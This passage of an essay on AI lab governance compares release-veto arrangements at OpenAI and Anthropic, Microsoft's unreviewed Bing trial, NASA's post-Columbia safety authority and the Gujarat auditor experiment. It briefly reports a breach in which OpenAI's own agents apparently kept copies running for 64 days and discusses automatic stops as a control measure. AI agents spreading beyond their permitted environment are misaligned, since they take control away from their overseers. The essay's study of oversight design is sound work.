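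In November 2026, OpenAI described safeguards for research, use by its own staff, and public release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. If monitoring finds that a model in training has reached the internet, the system stops the work automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that carries out such stops. This system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also does so if the system itself fails.

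Speed was only part of the problem in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI took 64 days to find the last running copy, and at most ten of those days came after it began to realise that its own agents were responsible. Control Room could have saved most of those ten days. For the rest of the time, nobody with enough authority had decided to stop the agents. The automatic stop is more valuable here because it doesn't require anyone to decide. If it had existed on May 26 and monitors had been running, it might have ended the run that day.

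These arrangements may soon change. OpenAI told Axios in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023. A reviewer should check whether the new version still lets leaders reject the advisory group's advice, and find out who decided to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributes that decision only to the company.

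### Anthropic's officer and trust

If a release at Anthropic requires both the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to agree, the officer can veto it, so a reviewer should ask what happens when the two disagree. The officer's independence is also in doubt, because in 2024 the company gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a founder with about as much to lose from a delay as the other founders. Whoever holds the post now, the reviewer should fill in the fourth column of the decision table before counting the officer as a check on the chief executive.

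The financially disinterested trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust have better incentives. Anthropic's registration statement sets out how the trust shares power with everyone else:

- The trust holds a special class of shares with which it can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors.
- The founders will jointly control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors.
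- Employees other than the founders will receive voting shares that count only on certain limited matters.

None of these three classes gives its holders any right to profits. The founders and employees, however, own ordinary equity as well.

Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. The trust would take control once enough founders had left. He also thinks the trust looks designed more for good corporate governance than for AI safety. The company needs some way to remove trustees who behave badly, and requiring founders and employees to agree is better than letting the founders do it alone. But both groups lose money when a delay lowers the share price. Some employees might still side with the trust, as the signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" suggest. A reviewer should check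 the exact majorities required and whether employees keep their votes after leaving.

Even if nobody overrules it, the trust is a slow way to stop a launch. Its published power is over directors, so it would have to persuade or replace the directors it had elected, who would then have to instruct or dismiss the chief executive. If the trust had elected four of seven directors, one of them could defeat the attempt by voting with the three it hadn't elected. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023, and he was reinstated within days. The trust would be more useful in a fast-moving dispute if the board had already given someone it trusted the right to postpone a release for a few weeks.

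### The Bing test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a June 2024 New York Times article that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Some OpenAI staff believed the new Bing contained an unreleased version of GPT-4. Kokotajlo said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and did nothing to prevent a wider release.

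Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, it confirmed that Bing had used an early version of the model in a small trial and that the board had not reviewed the trial beforehand, although the board later approved it. The lack of prior review is therefore well established, but the rest of the claim relies on Kokotajlo's account of what colleagues had told him.

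The people running the trial went ahead without asking the board, so nobody had to overrule it. They may have thought a small trial did not count as a release. A veto right needs a definition of "release" that covers trials and staged launches, and a technical lock that prevents a team from starting either without approval.

| Body | Who sits on it | What it can do | Who can overrule it | Record of overruling |
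|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Internal safety leaders | Recommend | Company leadership | Written reasons for accepting the risk |
| OpenAI's board committee | Directors | Delay a launch | In principle, the full board | Board minutes |
| OpenAI's reviewers of training runs | Senior leaders | Each can veto a run | Nobody named | A dissent report and the team's reply, whatever the decision |
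| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Executives | Judge whether a risk assessment is adequate | The board | Unclear |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees with no financial stake | Elect and remove most directors | Founders and employees together | A shareholder vote |
| Microsoft and OpenAI's joint board | Representatives of both companies | Review a model before release | Microsoft's Bing trial bypassed it | None public until a former employee spoke |

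Every body that deals directly with individual releases includes insiders or depends on them for information. The trustees are the most independent but the least directly involved in release decisions.

### What NASA did after Columbia

*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, proposes requiring approval from each of four groups before a risky deployment, and giving each group a "big red button" for emergencies. It argues that this would have prevented the Challenger launch, where the engineers could only advise. A veto held by the engineers would probably have stopped the launch, but one held by their company, Morton Thiokol, would not have, because its managers reversed the engineers' advice.

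NASA tried something similar after losing the shuttle Columbia in 2003. Foam from the fuel tank had damaged a wing at launch. Engineers wanted pictures of the damage, but managers did not obtain them. The official investigation found that the shuttle programme was responsible for its own schedule, costs and technical requirements, so managers under pressure to launch could waive the rules that might stop them. The investigation recommended an independent technical authority to control the requirements and every waiver. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

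NASA created the authority and later divided it among engineering, safety and health officials, whose funding does not come from the projects they check. If one of them disagrees with a project manager, the dispute can go up to the head of the agency.

In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its chief safety officer both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might come off parts of its fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. Both officials put their objections in writing, and Griffin explained publicly that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle, and that waiting would put later flights under more schedule pressure. The two officials accepted the first argument and did not fight the decision further. Discovery flew in July and landed safely.

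The safe landing is almost no evidence of who was right, since even a flight with a 5% chance of disaster lands safely 95% of the time. The procedure worked better than the one before Challenger in that the person who accepted the risk knew about the objection, took responsibility for the decision and had to defend his reasons. An AI developer could easily copy this. The funding would be harder to copy, because a developer's shareholders profit from a release, while NASA's headquarters does not profit when a shuttle launches on time.

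### Auditors under the White House Accord

Outside auditors could supply some of the independence that insiders lack. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

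| Deadline | Commitment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can delay a release |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor must finish, and who sees the findings |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How far away the dates can be |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Who decides whether the standards are strict enough |
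| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | What happens if the company has not complied |

The deadlines are in an awkward order, because an auditor could start work a month before the company has any standards to audit against, and the committee could also meet before the standards exist. Some of the wording is also weak. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim to" hold the board meeting, so a company that tried and failed to hold it would still have kept its promise.

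None of the dated commitments gives an auditor the power to stop a release. An auditor can still make a veto more effective by telling directors when a test was rushed or an overruling went unrecorded. The larger weakness is that each company hires its own auditor, so an auditor who wants to keep the contract has a reason to avoid upsetting the company, much as a tester has a reason to avoid upsetting her manager.

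### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

There is unusually good evidence on this problem from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, industrial plants there with a high potential for pollution had been required to hire an auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the plant and the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. All 473 plants in two regions that were eligible for these audits took part, and the researchers chose half of them at random for a package of four changes:

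1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee that covered the cost of proper measurements and left a modest profit.
3. An independent agency returned, usually within a couple of weeks, to repeat a random sample of the measurements. Auditors knew that there was a 20% chance of this, but the visits were unannounced.
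4. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate these repeat measurements showed them to be.

The other plants kept choosing and paying their auditors. Near the end of the second year, the agency made unannounced visits to a sample of these plants too, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with actual pollution in both groups.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal standard. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than suspiciously low ones. Some auditors had probably not measured anything. Plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the readings.

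Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, a fall of 23 percentage points. Some auditors worked for plants in both groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully for the plants under the new incentives, so it is hard to blame the old results on a few dishonest people.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). The dirtiest plants cut their emissions the most. Duflo and colleagues think this was because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, and those plants now expected to be caught.

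The experiment cannot separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant in the new scheme received all of them. Other, non-randomized evidence suggests that paying for accuracy in the second year had its own effect. The rechecks must also have been hard to ignore, because an auditor who falsified the results of ten visits, each with a 20% chance of a recheck, would have had an 89% chance of at least one recheck.

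### Applying the result to AI auditors

Gujarat already had rules against corrupt auditors before the experiment. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for inaccurate reports. The system was still largely corrupt. A reviewer should therefore not be satisfied with rotation rules and a code of conduct if the company still chooses and pays the auditor.

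An AI auditor may depend even more on each client than audit teams in Gujarat did. A Gujarat team could take up to 15 plants, and a team with 15 clients paying equally would lose about 7% of its income if one left. An AI auditor whose only clients were the six signatories, also paying equally, would lose 17%.

OpenAI has begun a separate scheme with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) sets rules on conflicts of interest, disputes, publication and cooling-off periods (which usually stop people from moving straight between an assessor and the company it assessed). These groups depend on their reputation for honesty, which makes them more likely to resist pressure than the cheapest auditors in Gujarat. But OpenAI selected them, and a company can influence an assessment by setting its scope as well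 as its price. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach had only six days and could not examine the decision in May.

The signatories could adopt most of the Gujarat scheme by paying into a common fund, letting an outside body assign auditors at random, and paying a second auditor to repeat a fifth of the tests. Protecting trade secrets is the main practical obstacle, because an auditor who moved between competitors would learn each company's methods. Strict confidentiality rules could reduce this risk, but they should not stop the auditor from reporting danger to a regulator.

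Paying auditors for accuracy is harder in AI than in pollution control, where two honest measurements should roughly agree. Two honest AI tests may differ because one tester found a better way to draw out the model's abilities. An auditor's pay should therefore fall only if the logs show that she skipped agreed work, as with a tester's deferred pay.

More honest audits also changed the plants' behaviour only because the plants feared the regulator. The Accord does not require any regulator to act on an auditor's findings, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the framework binding. OpenAI has supported two relevant California bills, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. Until a law requires somebody to respond to the findings, the board committee has to do it.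 A director should ask to receive the auditor's report directly, before management has edited it.

### Objections to veto rights

Critics of vetoes have a good point about delay. In the opening example, an officer who stopped every release would waste $200 million on each one with a 0.5% chance of an accident. Giving her a deadline would create the same pressure as the FDA's review targets. A better remedy is to let the length of a stop determine who can order it. At $10 million a day, a three-day stop costs $30 million. If three days are enough to find and fix the fault, the stop is worthwhile when the chance of a $20 billion accident is above 0.15%, a tenth of the threshold for a month-long stop. A developer could therefore let any senior tester stop a launch for three days, but require the officer's written reasons for a month-long stop and a vote of independent directors for anything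 longer.

Capture is harder to prevent. A veto holder who works alongside the launch team for years will come to share its view of what is normal, as NASA's engineers came to accept damaged seals. Management can also arrange for bad news to pass through one person. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. A single leader can coordinate their work, but if she misjudged a risk or gave in to pressure, nobody else in that reporting line could correct her. Each of the three leaders should be able to go straight to the board committee. Fixed terms and cash pay also help, as would a second veto holder appointed by the trustees or independent directors.

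An officer who has come to side with the people she is supposed to check can be worse than having no officer, because her approval reassures people who would otherwise have asked questions. A long run of approvals is a warning sign, unless launch teams have been dropping their bad requests before she sees them.

The third danger is that everyone else relaxes because safety has become the officer's job. Suppose engineers catch 80% of serious faults before the officer sees the model, and she catches half of the rest. Together they catch 90%. If the engineers start leaving the checking to her and catch only 60%, she still catches half of what remains, but the total falls to 80% and the company is no safer than it was without her.

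When an officer has the power to stop a release, engineers may rely on her to catch their mistakes. Psychologists found a similar diffusion of responsibility among bystanders, but a company can do more about it than a group of strangers can. OpenAI's guidelines reportedly make the senior leader of each training run directly responsible for its safety case and for responding to any incident, and count this in the leader's performance review. That is the right principle, provided that reviewers take it seriously. The officer can also send a model back as soon as she finds a fault that the engineers should have caught, without looking for others, so that careless teams lose time. A director can check whether engineers are becoming less careful by counting the serious faults that reach the officer. If the number rises after she takes the job, while the models and tests stay much the same, the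 engineers have probably begun to rely on her.
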